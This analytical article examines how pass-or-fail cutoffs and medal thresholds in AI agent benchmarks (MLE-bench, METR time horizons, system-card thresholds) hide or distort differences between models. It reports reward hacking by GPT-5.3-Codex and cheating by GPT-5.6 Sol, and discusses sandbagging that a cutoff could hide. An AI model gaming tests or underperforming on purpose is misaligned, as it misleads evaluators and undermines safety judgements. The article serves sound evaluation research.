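On Jigsaw, the median and bronze scores are only 0.0056 apart, but about 40% of the human teams finished between them. With a gap this narrow, small random differences in training can decide whether an agent wins a medal. If an agent typically scored 0.986 and its runs varied by 0.002, it would win a medal on some runs and not on others. We could then infer little about its skill from a missing medal, and an extra medal would be weak evidence that a new version was better.

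Random Acts of Pizza asks entrants to predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Its band is about 16 times as wide, from 0.5996 to 0.6921, so a mediocre model is less likely to cross it by luck. However, a wide band can also hide a lot of progress. An agent could improve from 0.60 to 0.69, moving from the middle of the field to almost the top 100 of 462 teams, without winning a medal.

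"Wide" and "narrow" here refer to the raw score. The comparison changes if the band is measured as a share of the distance from the median to a perfect AUC of 1. Going from the median to bronze covers 29% of that distance on Jigsaw and 23% on Random Acts of Pizza, so Jigsaw has the wider band by this measure, and crossing it may well take more skill. To judge whether a near miss was bad luck, an evaluator needs to compare the band with the variation between repeated runs, which the thresholds don't show.

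A near miss on bronze can fall at very different points on a continuous scale, depending on the competition. On a linear scale with the median at 0 and gold at 1, an agent that misses bronze by 0.0001 scores 0.83 on Jigsaw and 0.24 on Random Acts of Pizza. Both results count as zero in the medal rate.

The thresholds above bronze are just as uneven. On Random Acts of Pizza, 14 of Ko and colleagues' 18 submissions won a medal, but none reached the AUC of 0.9791 required for gold. The 50th team scored only 0.7648. A gap that large suggests that the top teams found something in the data that the others missed, rather than simply training better models. If so, gold in this competition partly measures whether an agent finds it too.

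On English Text Normalization, where entrants convert written text into the words a person would say aloud, the median and bronze thresholds are the same to four decimal places. Bronze goes to the top 100 of the 261 teams, and the around 30 teams between 100th place and the median had practically the same score. An agent can therefore win a medal there with a roughly average result, whereas it would have to place in the top 10% to win bronze on Jigsaw.

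### The aerial cactus competition

Aerial Cactus Identification has the most extreme cutoff of the six. Entrants had to build a model that detects whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus. The metric is again AUC, and the task was easy enough that 150 of the 1,221 teams scored a perfect 1.

Under the medal rules, gold goes to the top 12 teams, silver to the top 5% (about 61), and bronze to the top 10% (about 122). All of these ranks fall within the 150 teams that scored 1, so the threshold for every medal is exactly 1. A perfect submission wins gold, but Ko and colleagues point out that a score of 0.99996 earns no medal.

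That score means the model puts about one in 25,000 pairs of photographs in the wrong order, where each pair has one photograph with a cactus and one without. MLE-bench took its test set of roughly 3,300 photographs from the original training data because Kaggle's test answers were not available. These photographs form at most about 2.7 million such pairs, so the model gets at most about a hundred wrong, and one badly misjudged photograph could account for all of them.

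The new test set makes this cutoff harder to interpret. The 150 human teams got perfect scores on Kaggle's original 4,000 test photographs, and nobody knows how many of their models would also have been perfect on the new ones. A single ambiguous photograph in the new set could prevent even a model as good as theirs from earning any medal.

Ties at the top don't always mean that a model needs the top score to win a medal. In a competition to identify plant species from their leaves, 24 of 1,596 teams had a perfect log loss of 0, the score required for gold. But silver and bronze go to many more than 24 teams, so a model that narrowly misses a perfect score still wins a medal. In the cactus competition, the tied group is large enough to include the bronze cutoff.

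Only two of Ko and colleagues' 18 cactus submissions won a medal. An agent doing its best can easily finish just below a cutoff like this one, because the scores of very good models cluster just under a perfect score. One such result is not evidence of sandbagging, whether or not the agent could know the cutoff.

### Leaderboard percentile

Ko and colleagues use medals only for comparison with other work and base their conclusions on leaderboard percentile, the share of human entries that a submission beats:

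$$P = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of human entries with a worse score}}{\text{total number of human entries}}$$

In the cactus competition, 150 of the 1,221 teams tied with a perfect score. A submission scoring 0.99996 beats the other 1,071 teams, so its percentile is $100 \times 1{,}071/1{,}221$, or 87.7. A perfect submission beats the same 1,071 teams and ties with the rest, so its percentile is also 87.7. Under the medal rules, the perfect submission gets a gold and the 0.99996 submission gets no medal.

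Percentile also avoids the choice of units that complicates normalized scores, because it depends only on the order of the submissions. It needs no reference solution, since it compares the agent with the human entries. This makes it easier to average over competitions with different metrics. An agent can win more medals than another and still have a lower average percentile.

The drawback is that percentile depends on how the human scores are distributed. When many of them are close together, a small gain in raw score can move an agent past many competitors. On English Text Normalization, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th, so the agent gains 41 percentile points from 2.6 percentage points of accuracy.

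When human scores are far apart, a large gain in score can raise an agent's percentile only slightly. On Random Acts of Pizza, the silver threshold is at about the 89th percentile and the gold threshold at about the 98th. An agent would have to raise its AUC from 0.7648 to 0.9791 to gain those nine percentile points. Percentile therefore measures progress relative to a particular group of people, and equal gains in percentile may reflect very unequal changes in the model.

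Percentile also has a floor and a cap. Ko and colleagues give an invalid submission 0, the same as a valid one that is worse than every human entry. A submission that beats every human entry gets 100, and further improvement adds nothing. As agents become better than the best entrants on these fixed leaderboards, percentile will increasingly hide the differences between agents.

MLE-Dojo, another benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, has a rank-based score with the same general purpose. This score, HumanRank, measures an agent's leaderboard performance relative to human competitors. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a HumanRank of 54.09 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 62 of MLE-Dojo's tasks.

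An evaluator can also use several cutoffs. Zhou and colleagues do this when they train models on small artificial competitions. A model earns up to 0.1 for using the required format, 0.3 for producing a valid submission, and 0.1 for reaching a threshold that stands for the median. It earns another 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. A bronze-level result with perfect formatting earns 0.7, and a gold-level one earns 1. This scale distinguishes a median result from a failed one, but the score still jumps at each threshold, so a result just below bronze earns the same as one that barely reaches the median.

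### Recent medal rates

Medal rates have risen well above the 16.9% that o1-preview achieved in October 2024, but the published figures come from very different tests. Many researchers use only MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues rated least complex. On these easier competitions, o1-preview won a medal in 34.3% of its attempts, about twice its rate on the full benchmark.

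In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won medals in seven of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions (31.8%). They used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and running code. The model beat the median only in those seven competitions, so none of its results fell between the median and bronze. The medal rate of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, depended heavily on the scaffold. It was 9.1% with one scaffold, 18.2% with ReAct and 27.3% with AIDE. With only 22 competitions, each medal changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

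Ko and colleagues' results, published in October 2026, also come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. They used 17 of the Lite competitions and left out five on which their agents rarely made progress. In three eight-hour runs on each competition, the ordinary AIDE agent won 11 medals in 51 attempts, or 21.6%. The five modified versions each won between 9 and 14 medals.

The highest of these recent figures on all 75 competitions is 80.0%, or 60 medals. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, August 2026) reports it for PRAXIST, a system developed by their company, Sapient Intelligence. PRAXIST runs several agents in parallel, scores what they produce and passes the lessons on to the next round of agents, so its rate describes the result of a long search rather than a single attempt.

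Li and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. It won medals in 55 of the 75 competitions, or 73.3%. Model use cost about $512 per competition, compared with about $41 for PRAXIST. These figures come from PRAXIST's developer, and a difference of five medals in 75 competitions could be luck. The difference in gold medals was larger, with 49 for PRAXIST and 34 for Claude Code.

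## How much does a pass-or-fail verdict discard?

The size of PRAXIST's lead over Claude Code depends on which medals one counts. Researchers can measure what a cutoff discards by rescoring finished runs without it. Dong and colleagues did this for five benchmarks with a continuous result for every run. They scored each run as pass or fail, then with partial credit up to a reference result, and, where the data allowed, on a scale that also gave credit for beating the reference.

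### Tiers and the saturation index

A leaderboard always puts agents in order, but adjacent agents may differ only by chance. Dong and colleagues therefore group agents into tiers. Going down the ranking from the best agent, they add each agent to the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new tier. They test significance by shuffling the agents' names within each task to see how large a gap appears by chance. This keeps the probability of any false split to about 5%. If one way of scoring gives more tiers than another for the same runs, it has preserved more of the differences between agents.

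They also report a saturation index. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models, and found signs of this in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. Dong and colleagues adapt their index to compare the first and fifth models task by task:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sigma_d}\, n^{1/4}$$

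Here $\bar{d}$ is the average gap between the two models over $n$ tasks, and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of that gap from task to task. If the models are equal on average, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. On 40 tasks, the index is 0.78 for an average gap of a fifth of a standard deviation and 0.03 for a gap of three quarters of a standard deviation. A low index means the leading models are well separated.

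An ordinary significance test would use the square root of $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose a weaker dependence on $n$ so that very large benchmarks would not dominate their results. When they used the full size of each test set instead, the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band (the bands run from "very low" to "very high"). The index is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of scoring the same runs than as an absolute measure.

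### A pass mark at the median human

The official score on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, is a model's average contest performance. It separates the ten best of 145 models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs, counting a contest as a pass if the model reached the level of the median human entrant. The top ten then fell into a single tier, and the saturation index rose from 0.07 to 1.00. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests.

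Information theory gives a rough idea of the loss. If a share $p$ of results pass, a verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when half the results pass, but only 0.17 bits when 39 out of 40 do. The same holds if 39 out of 40 fail, so a cutoff is most informative about agents that pass it about half the time.

Partial credit for results below the median human didn't restore the tiers, because the leading models rarely finished there. Credit for the margin above the median restored all three, even when everything below it still counted as a fail. The exact number of tiers is uncertain with only 40 contests, but when Dong and colleagues redrew the contests at random, the pass mark gave one tier every time, while the log-ratio capped at 3 gave at least two in 99.6% of draws.

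The pass mark distorted the ranking of the whole field much less. Among the 95 models released after 2025, the ranking by passes agreed with the ranking by contest rating at 0.91, on a scale where 1 means identical order. The ranking by capped log-ratio reached 0.94. The pass mark mainly discarded differences among the best models, in results above the cutoff. This comparison is therefore little help in assessing an agent that deliberately stays below a cutoff.

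### Raising the pass mark

When a test becomes too easy, the usual response is to use a harder one. Dong and colleagues could try this on ALE-Bench without new runs by moving the pass mark and recounting the passes. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with the 95 later ones, some of whose release dates they had to estimate.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in top ten, earlier models | Earlier models with zero on every contest | Tiers in top ten, later models | Later models with zero on every contest |
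|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 | 73% |
| Pass mark tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per contest | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |
| Log-ratio capped at 3 | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

A pass mark at the level of the contest winner separates the best recent models but gives most others zero. The mark that best separated the earlier models puts the top ten later models in one tier. Dong and colleagues also set a different mark for each contest, at a level half the earlier models would pass, but the top ten later models still tied. Moving a single cutoff changes which models it can distinguish but doesn't widen the range of ability it covers. A real new version of a benchmark would also add new tasks, which this experiment did not simulate.

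Using several cutoffs per task works much better than using one, and six did as well as the continuous score. Kaggle's three medals could serve as such cutoffs, but MLE-bench's headline figure counts all medals equally.

### Models with equal passes on Terminal-Bench

Some pass-or-fail tests measure a continuous quantity and then discard it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. In one, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a threshold and records only whether the agent passed. Dong and colleagues found 18 tasks of this kind, about a fifth of the benchmark. They found none in samples from three other agent benchmarks. Those benchmarks' tests check for a correct end state or something else without a natural scale, so there may be no discarded number to recover.

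In a re-run of 13 of the 18 tasks, with the tests changed only to print the quantity, four models attempted each task three times, for a total of 156 runs. Judged by passes, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied, and GPT-5.3-Codex differed from them.

The three tied models differed widely in the printed quantities. On a task to optimise an investment portfolio calculation, every run by all three passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9, while the other two models' was 1.3, about the same as the reference solution's. On another task, to recover a damaged model, the median squared error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all 13 tasks, 69% of the passing runs beat the reference.

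The evidence for an overall ranking of the models is weaker than the evidence for large gaps on individual tasks, because each median comes from only three runs. The printed quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while passes separated three. The extra pair was Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose difference was no longer significant when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing runs.

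Printing the quantity also exposed two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex that had passed by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The original tests counted both as ordinary successes, but the printed values stood out. These are only two cases, but they give a practical reason to keep the number even when the official result is a pass or a fail.

### Medals compared with percentile

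ALE-Bench shows what a cutoff discards when most results are above it. In an appendix to *MLE-World*, Ko and colleagues examine agents that usually fall below the medal thresholds, comparing medals with leaderboard percentile for the 306 eight-hour runs by ordinary AIDE and its five modified versions.

The agents won 31 golds, but 17 of these came from the small competition on insulting comments. Twelve competitions produced no gold, and nine produced no medal. In those nine, every version has a medal rate of zero, however much their results differ. In one of these, about identifying birds, the average percentile ranged from 0 for the weakest versions to 36.6 for the strongest. Three versions never made a valid submission there, so this range partly reflects whether an agent finished.

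Gold-medal rate and mean percentile can also rank agents in opposite orders. Ordinary AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its attempts, compared with 5.9% for Fusion, a version that combines several candidate programs into one. But Fusion had the higher mean percentile, 47.2 to AIDE's 36.9. Each won 11 medals in total.

AIDE won six golds to Fusion's three, but the gold rate doesn't show how poor many of AIDE's other results were. Eleven of its 51 submissions were invalid, compared with two of Fusion's. Its valid submissions without a gold averaged about the 38th percentile, and Fusion's averaged the 46th. The gold counts are also small, and one lucky or unlucky run changes the rate by about two percentage points.

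The percentile gap was not very stable either. When Ko and colleagues ran the two versions for 12 hours, AIDE averaged 45.4 and Fusion 47.5. The difference of 2.1 points had a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be chance. The eight-hour results show that gold rate and percentile can lead to different conclusions about the same runs, but they don't show that Fusion is reliably the better agent.

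A similar disagreement appears among much stronger agents. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran their agent three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions and compared its results with those published for CobraAgent. Both agents had 24 hours, but AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one.

| Measure after 24 hours | AIRA2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | CobraAgent |
|---|---|---|
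| Any medal | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| Silver or gold | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Gold | 41.1% | 16.7% |
| Mean percentile | 81.5 | 72.7 |

CobraAgent's lead in medals could be due to chance, but AIRA2's lead in golds is much too large for that. The percentiles also suggest that the two agents failed differently. If medal-winning runs averaged the 90th percentile for both, the remaining runs would have averaged about the 8th percentile for CobraAgent and the 59th for AIRA2. AIRA2's medal runs probably averaged above the 90th because a higher share of them were golds, which would lower the 59 somewhat. Even so, many of AIRA2's runs without a medal must have been respectable, while most of CobraAgent's were probably close to complete failures, and the medal rate counts all of them as zero.

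Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile because random variation near a medal threshold makes the medal rate noisy, and because an agent can improve on a hard competition, say from the 5th percentile to the 55th, without earning a medal. These are good reasons, but using percentile also favours their own agent over CobraAgent. Ko and colleagues likewise introduce new versions of AIDE that look better by percentile than by medals.

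Ko and colleagues also cite a precedent for using a continuous normalized score. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) use one in *AI Research Preference Models* for AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks taken from recent papers. Several of these researchers also worked on AIRA2, so this is not an independent endorsement. Their scale sets the worst score by any agent to 0 and the best published result to 1, and scores in between depend on the logarithm of the distance from a perfect result. Suppose the worst agent is right 50% of the time and the published record is 95%. An agent that reaches 90% then scores 0.70, because it cuts the error rate fivefold and the record cuts it tenfold. That agent would get no credit if the pass mark were set at the published record.

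Foster and colleagues used the scale to test whether an agent does better when a language model helps it choose which experiments to run. The average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with this help, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small trial experiments. Their work shows how a continuous score can record progress below the best published result, but they do not report a pass-or-fail version, so it doesn't measure what a cutoff would have lost.

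### Where medals separated models better

Dong and colleagues expected credit for beating the reference to help mainly where a pass mark had become too easy, and their results on the other benchmarks mostly support this. Each cell below gives the number of tiers among the top ten models, with the saturation index in brackets. SWE-fficiency has only seven models. AlgoTune is a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs.

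| Benchmark | Pass mark | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above the reference as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Median human | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.93) | 3 (0.03) |
| SWE-fficiency | Expert's speedup | 4 (0.10) | 5 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |
| AlgoTune | 1.1 times the reference speed | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.58) |
| METR's 210 tasks | METR's own success cutoff | 3 (0.51) | 3 (0.55) | Not available |
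| MLE-bench | Medal | 4 (0.10) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.73) |

A crude pass-or-fail verdict can preserve more information than a continuous score combined with an unsuitable average. On SWE-fficiency, the verdict sorted agents into four tiers, while the benchmark's official harmonic mean put them all in one.

On METR's tasks, converting the scores to pass or fail made almost no difference. Only 3.7% of runs beat the reference, so capping scores at the reference could hide little. But this is weak evidence about RE-Bench, which supplied only five of the 228 METR tasks in *Messier*, a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). The rest come from two other sets of tasks, so an effect on RE-Bench could easily disappear in the average.

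MLE-bench clearly contradicts the case for continuous scores. Medals separated the leading models into four tiers, with an index of 0.10. The continuous score, a linear scale from the median human submission to gold, gave three tiers and an index of 0.73. Over 74 competitions, these values imply an average gap between the first and fifth models of about 0.52 standard deviations with medals and 0.19 with the continuous score.

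One reason is that the medal thresholds were still hard enough that the leading models reached them at different rates. Another, according to Dong and colleagues, is that Kaggle metrics have a heavy tail, meaning that a few competitions produce scores far from the rest. Suppose the bronze threshold is 0.8 in each of ten competitions. One agent scores 0.9 in eight of them and 0 in two. Another scores 0.5 in eight, 3 in one and 0 in one. Their average scores are close, at 0.72 and 0.70, but the first agent wins eight medals and the second wins one. The medal rate shows the difference between the agents more clearly because it ignores the size of the exceptional score.

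Extreme scores above gold explain at most part of the result, because capping scores at 1 removes them and the index was still 0.52, much worse than with medals. The uneven spacing of Kaggle leaderboards probably contributes, since a result just at bronze scores far higher on this scale in some competitions than in others. Medals give all such results equal credit because they depend on rank. Leaderboard percentile also depends on rank and might avoid the problem without a cutoff, but Dong and colleagues did not include it in their MLE-bench comparison.

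The medals on MLE-bench may separate the models more clearly without measuring their ability any better. Rankings on ALE-Bench can be checked against contest ratings, but the MLE-bench comparison has no such check. Still, the result is a good reason not to replace medals with a single continuous average.

### Large changes in score, small changes in order

A change in scoring can alter every score but leave the ranking almost intact. Krsteski and colleagues re-scored runs from three benchmarks of office and customer-service work that use several checks to decide whether an agent has completed a task. They compared the official scoring, which mainly or entirely required a run to pass every check, with partial credit, the share of checks passed.

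The difference was greatest on HarveyAI-Lab, a set of 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each. Only 0.17% of runs passed every check, but the average run passed 29% of them. A reader who saw only the official score would think the agents could do almost nothing. Yet ranking the five agents by full passes gave nearly the same order as ranking them by partial credit, with a rank correlation of 0.975. With five agents, the correlation takes that value if the stricter rule ties two of them and changes nothing else. The correlations on the other two benchmarks were 0.986 and 1.000.

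Krsteski and colleagues warn that these comparisons involve few agents. Partial credit here is also a count of checks, not a continuous quantity like running time or loss. But the results show how the effect of a cutoff depends on what an evaluator wants to know. Using the stricter rule would have made little difference to someone choosing the best of five agents, but it would have badly misled someone judging how much legal work any of them could do.

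These studies measure how much a cutoff hides about ordinary differences in skill, luck and computing resources. None of them included agents known to be sandbagging, so they cannot show whether a continuous score would reveal a deliberately weak result. A speedup of 1.3 on the portfolio task, for example, would look the same whether the model had done its best or stopped early on purpose.

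## Which safety judgements depend on a cutoff?

A score, such as a speedup of 1.3, becomes a safety judgement only when someone decides whether it is high enough to act on. An evaluator may decide this within a task by counting each run as a success or a failure. A developer may compare a model's total benchmark score with a level it has chosen, or its safety framework may require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold.

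### METR's cutoff inside each task

METR's time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated it using RE-Bench's seven tasks, 97 from HCAST, whose software tasks take people between a minute and 30 hours, and 66 single-step tasks that take seconds. The calculation requires every run to be counted as a success or a failure, but some of these tasks produce continuous scores.

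For those tasks, METR sets a cutoff that represents human performance. On HCAST, METR measures how long people need to reach a target score, and an agent succeeds if it reaches the same score. On RE-Bench, where the time is fixed at eight hours, the cutoff is the average score of human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours.

In one of the longer tasks, the agent has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. If 30 is the target score, a speedup of 29 counts as a failure.

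The RE-Bench cutoffs are probably well below the reference solutions, because human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours. If the average on the kernel task was also 0.64, a 2.5 ms kernel fails, while a 2.3 ms kernel passes and gets the same credit as the 1.6 ms reference. Human-level cutoffs are still hard to meet, since only 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

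$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%. If $\beta$ is 1, the formula reduces to $p = h/(h+t)$, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

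The curve contains no information about near misses. Suppose the cutoff is 0.64 on every RE-Bench task, and one agent always scores 0.63 while another always scores 0.65. All of the first agent's runs count as failures at eight hours and all of the second's count as successes, so their estimated horizons could differ greatly. Real agents' scores vary from run to run, which makes the jump in estimated horizon less abrupt.

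Binarizing scores doesn't seem to have distorted METR's main results in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend with both binarized and continuous scores. But only seven of their 170 tasks came from RE-Bench, so this check doesn't show how much information RE-Bench's cutoffs discard.

Evaluators must also decide how to count cheating. METR detected so much cheating when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider the resulting time horizon robust. According to OpenAI, METR instead used other test results and reports of incidents to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

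### When nearly every run passes

METR has released the pass/fail results for RE-Bench from its time-horizon runs. GPT-4o never passed, o3 passed 19% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6 97%.

Pass rates did not rise with every new model. GPT-5.2 passed 35% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 25%, both below GPT-5. With about eight runs per task, the usual number in Kwa and colleagues' study, the 13-percentage-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex could be chance. It could also mean that GPT-5.3-Codex was less skilled at these tasks, or that many of its results fell just short. It is impossible to tell which from the verdicts alone, but the raw scores would at least show how many failures were close.

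The more serious problem is that Claude Opus 4.6's 97% pass rate leaves almost no room for improvement. With $\beta$ set to 1 and only RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks included, the formula above gives a horizon of about 5 hours for GPT-5, 13 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 300 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6's exact pass rate, 97.4%, is what 38 successes in 39 runs would give. One more failure would have cut the estimate to about 150 hours, and one fewer would have made it infinite.

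METR avoids such extreme results by fitting the curve to the whole set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave an estimate of 320 minutes, or a little over five hours, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. But as models complete the eight-hour tasks, the estimate depends more on the longest ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured rather than estimated human times. METR also acknowledges that the latest models fail relatively few tasks in the set.

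A near-full pass rate is good evidence that a model can match the average expert on these tasks within their time limit. But it does not show how far the model is above that level, and the median-human pass mark on ALE-Bench has the same problem. A successor to Claude Opus 4.6 could be much better at this work and still raise the pass rate by less than three percentage points.

### Benchmark totals in system cards

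In a system card, a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Some cards compare the model's total score on a benchmark with an indicative threshold, a level that the developer treats as a sign of dangerous ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports five tests of AI self-improvement. In one, the model has to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. These bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78.05%, below the indicative threshold for High capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards.

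OpenAI doesn't give that threshold as a number in its discussion of the result. A score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs, so if each bug counts equally, Astra could have been one to nine bugs short. A reader who knew only that the model was below the threshold couldn't tell how close it came.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the way refusals are counted can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Astra scored 63.33% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals and other answers left incomplete for safety reasons as successes, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure so that safety training does not make a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators can correct for refusals because they are visible, but this correction would not catch a model that gave poor answers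 on purpose.

The other self-improvement tests produce continuous scores, but OpenAI does not name an indicative threshold for them. In its NanoGPT test, an agent must train a small language model to a required standard as quickly as possible. The score is the proportion of the original training time that the agent saves, with a floor at 0. A score of 1 would require training the model in no time. The best human solution scores 0.7238, a speedup of about 3.6 times.

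PostTrainBench Lite tests whether an agent can improve a language model through further training. Its scoring scale is linear, with the starting model at 0 and a version of it trained to follow instructions at 1. Scores are capped at 1, and a run that another model classifies as cheating scores 0.

OpenAI has also stopped using medals in its revised version of MLE-bench, which has 72 problems, including some released in 2025 and 2026. It generates a set of strong solutions by giving an AI system extra compute, then reports the tested agent's percentile rank among them. Because this rank compares the agent with AI solutions instead of Kaggle entrants, the 50th percentile does not directly show how the agent compares with the median human.

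Anthropic has a similar task in which a model speeds up training code. The company estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Its models' speedups rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A pass mark of 4x would have shown the change from fail to pass but none of the improvement after it.

Applying OpenAI's NanoGPT formula to these speedups shows the effect of the scale. The tasks differ, so this compares only the scoring methods. The logarithmic column uses a speedup of 4 as the reference.

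| Speedup | Pass mark at 4 | Proportion of time saved | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fail | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 52 | Pass | 0.98 | 2.85 |

A speedup of 52 is 13 times the human mark, but it raises the proportion of time saved by only 0.23. None of these columns shows that the model is 13 times as good as a person, partly because the person worked for at most eight hours and might have found further improvements with more time.

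Some tests are replaced before their scores can trigger a safety judgement. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it replaced two tests, one because models were close to the maximum score and the other because it contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. If a fifth of a test's problems are unsolvable, no model can score above 80% without cheating, so none would cross a threshold of 85%.

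### Thresholds in safety frameworks

The frameworks' own thresholds describe effects on research, which no benchmark measures directly. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined a model as having High capability in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level meant fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

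OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not reach High. The debugging result supports that conclusion, but a model could miss that test's threshold and still be a very useful assistant, or fix many bugs and still be little help in designing experiments. OpenAI also treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better elicitation might reveal more capability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic tests whether a model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, measured against a doubling of the pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated version of the threshold.

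Benchmarks can sometimes settle whether a model is below this threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in June that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross it, because the model scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The argument is reasonable if Anthropic was right about Mythos 5 and the scores reflect what Sonnet 5 can do. It doesn't need a numerical cutoff, but it can't be used for a model that scores higher than its predecessors.

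Claude Opus 4.6 was a harder case, as its RE-Bench pass rate suggests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers.

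A survey can cover parts of the job that benchmarks omit, such as choosing a useful experiment or noticing that a result makes no sense. But 16 people is a small sample, and they were judging their own employer's product. Turning their answers into a yes or no also requires a cutoff. If three of the 16 had thought the model could do the work, Anthropic would have had to decide whether three was enough.

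### A sustained doubling

Anthropic judges acceleration by whether the pace of AI development, a continuous quantity, has doubled. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, puts the model's R&D abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still considered the model far from substituting for its researchers. Its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in pace attributable to AI, and the results of outside testing were consistent with this.

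Whether the threshold is reached depends as much on the terms "sustained" and "attributable to AI" as on the number. Suppose development is going twice as fast, and additional computing power alone would have made it 1.25 times as fast. AI then accounts for a factor of only 1.6, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, and the threshold has not been reached. If better estimates showed that the computing power had contributed nothing, the same doubling would reach the threshold. The result also depends on whether two fast months count as a sustained change or a chance fluctuation.

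Internal productivity data can show a change without measuring the pace of research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that token output per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The increase could reflect twice as much useful research, but it could also come from longer programs or more failed experiments.

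In November, an outside review by METR came closer to measuring the pace. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This alone does not show that AI caused the doubling. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

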